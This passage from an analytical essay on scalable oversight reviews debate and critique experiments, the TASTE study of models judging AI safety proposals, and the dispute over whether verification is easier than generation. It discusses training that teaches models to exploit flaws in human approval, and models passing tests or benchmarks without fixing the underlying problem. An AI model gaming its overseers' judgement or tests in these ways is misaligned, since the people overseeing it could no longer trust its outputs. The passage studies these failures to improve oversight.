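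That last result is almost the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found with the same collection of stories. A more persuasive model misled judges when it argued alone, but helped them when an equally persuasive opponent could reply. The genuine quotations probably helped too, because an invented one would have been obvious. Wen and colleagues had trained their specialised reward model on judgements from Khan and colleagues' study, but gave it only one side's argument, without the other information those judges had.

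Help from AI can also make people's judgement worse. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and others (2021), who found that simple explanations from an AI system generally make people trust it too much, and that people do worse if they see its answer before trying the problem themselves. Judges most need help with subtle, misleading errors, but Wen and colleagues say that most studies of AI assistance, with the exception of Saunders and colleagues, never tested it on such errors.

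These experiments used models that are now obsolete, and most of the recent evidence on model-written criticism comes from peer review. The trial at AAAI's 2026 conference only surveyed people's opinions of the AI reviews, so nobody knows whether the reviews made their judgements more accurate, which Saunders and Khan could measure in their experiments.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and a model builds it. It measures success by how close a non-expert gets to the result an expert would have achieved. The paper argues against reviewing the finished code, because a reviewer would need considerable expertise and could confuse a programming bug with a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Avoiding code review is sensible because users often know what they want better than any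 expert does, even if they can't state it fully at the start. An oversight method can use that knowledge without teaching them to program.

### Judging proposals for AI safety research

Unlike reading-comprehension questions, much research has no right answer, at least until somebody has spent months on it. AI companies hope to automate research, including research on AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety proposals from bad ones. The experiment is at least as interesting for what it shows about the human experts.

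The researchers started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 what questions might have inspired these proposals, kept or wrote 45 such questions, and had the model write three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the resulting 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

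A researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to chance. Only judgements that researchers made with "strong" confidence after discussion matched clearly more often, at 68%. Discussion therefore didn't produce general agreement, but it seems to have made researchers' confidence a better indicator of whether others would agree with them.

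Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements. They kept the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. To estimate how well an expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. In the 85 pairs where these scores did not tie, they favoured the first researcher's preferred proposal 77% of the time.

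The 77% is therefore an estimate of how often experts agree on pairs chosen partly because one proposal seemed much better. It doesn't mean that experts can pick the better of any two proposals 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues use human agreement as the standard because many questions in AI safety have no clear measure of progress. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the preferred proposals may not have been the better ones.

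The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. The others, including Claude Opus 5, were no better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Even the 60% could be luck, because someone who guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, and the best of 19 guessers would quite often reach 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it did better than guessing. The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but with so few pairs it could be as small as a few points.

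Some of the models' mistakes had simple causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points, but this affected only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

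A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The schedule supports this, since researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A supervisor deciding how to spend a year's budget would take longer and would probably look up related work. Experts might agree more if they had more time, but they may also disagree about what is worth studying, which more time wouldn't resolve.

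*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. This comparison is closer to an outcome than experts' preferences are. The models often chose the same problems as people did, but rarely the same concrete approach.

In the same study, experts also compared AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. So the reviewers did not simply reward polish, and they could judge the work without knowing its source. Like the TASTE researchers, though, they predicted success rather than observing it.

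### Whether checking is easier than producing

Most plans for overseeing advanced AI assume that people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, defended this assumption in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong, because in almost every area of research and development, verifying something is in practice far easier than coming up with it.

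John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disagreed in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), arguing that the intuition comes from a special class of problems. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles, and most believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check. But this belief concerns only NP problems, so it doesn't imply that checking is easier than solving in general.

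Outside that class, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. Christiano's side can reasonably reply that a supervisor doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. The supervisor can ask for one that comes with a proof, and reject anything too complicated to check. This may rule out some good work, and it helps only where proofs are possible.

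Wentworth's more practical example was the portable air conditioner. A model with one hose blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house from outside. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it excellent ratings. He took this as evidence that markets don't fix problems customers don't notice. Christiano replied that the efficiency loss was smaller than Wentworth supposed, so the buyers may not have been badly mistaken. The example is still useful because it shows the difference between what customers can easily check, such as whether the air feels cold, and what they are paying for, which is a cooler house.

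The experiments support each of them on different tasks. Three examples favour Christiano. Looking up a reference takes a minute, however long it took to write the paper. A single failed test proves that a program is wrong. Epoch AI's staff could tell that six AI models had fallen short on real tasks from the group's own work; none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

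However, Wen and colleagues' students had to establish that a program had no faults, which is much harder than finding one. A program that passed all their tests could still fail most of the official ones. On the stories, checking was no easier than answering, because a judge who knows which of two options is right has already solved the problem. TASTE is the best evidence for Wentworth's view. A model could easily write 135 proposals, while ten researchers spent hours judging them and mostly disagreed. But the disagreement was harmless if most of the proposals were about equally good, and the 77% agreement on the clearest pairs suggests that researchers do better when a bad choice matters more.

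### Human approval as a weak signal

These results suggest three ways to interpret the experiments in which AI text went unnoticed. Wen and colleagues' work supports the most pessimistic, that people's approval was a poor guide to quality all along. On this view, the exam scripts and forum comments that went undetected are further examples of a known weakness in human judgment, and developers who train models on approval are relying on that flawed judgment.

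The argument is that people approve faulty work when they are busy, that their mistakes follow patterns, and that training then teaches models to exploit those patterns. The experiments with planted errors in journal papers support the first claim, as do the results from Wen and colleagues' judges. The correlations between the students' verdicts are good evidence for the second. The third has the weakest support because the training on the stories was so unusual, although the programs learned to pass the kind of simple tests that people write.

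Covert tests help little with any of these steps, because they usually record whether readers accepted a text but not whether it was wrong.

### Authorship and correctness

A more reassuring interpretation is that failing to recognise AI text is weak evidence about whether someone can judge it. Knowing who wrote something is not enough to judge it well, since Wen and colleagues' judges knew that every answer came from a machine and still misjudged between 31% and 58.5% of them. In TASTE, the same model wrote all the proposals, so a perfect detector of AI text would not have helped anyone choose between them.

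People may also not need to know that AI wrote a text in order to judge it, though the evidence for this is thinner. The reviewers in *IdeaTaste* found the AI proposals less promising even though they didn't know the source, and the scientists who assessed AI peer reviews mostly gave reasons for their assessments that had nothing to do with authorship.

Knowing who or what wrote a paper still helps a reader decide where to look for errors. A reader who knows that a chatbot wrote it has reason to look up the references first and to doubt any claim of personal experience, but still has to find the errors.

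### Oversight with assistance

Researchers who work on scalable oversight could object that the experiments with unnoticed texts tested unaided readers, whom they never proposed to rely on. The non-experts in a sandwiching experiment are by definition people who can't do the task without help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise describes scalable oversight as assessing AI on tasks where "human evaluation is limited by expertise, cost, or time".

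The objection is right about the proposals, but it doesn't settle whether the assistance works. For questions with known answers, there is fairly good evidence that it does. People did better with a chatbot they could question, with a critic that pointed out bugs and with two models debating each other. But all of those experiments depended on an answer key, and Bowman and colleagues could detect their participants' overconfidence only because they had one.

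For research proposals, the evidence is much weaker. A model that agrees with experts 60% of the time at best can't yet replace them, and the experts agree with each other too little for anyone to measure small improvements. A model with poor overall verdicts could still help by pointing out a flaw that the researcher then confirms, but TASTE didn't test this.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoid the difficulty by having AI systems work only on failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The AI researchers proposed training methods and data, and the benchmark scores showed which ones worked, so no person had to judge whether an idea sounded promising. The AI researchers significantly reduced all ten of the failures they worked on. A benchmark has the same weakness as the students' tests, because a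 model can learn to pass it while still having the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues therefore had to check that the improvements carried over to tests the AI researchers had not been working towards.
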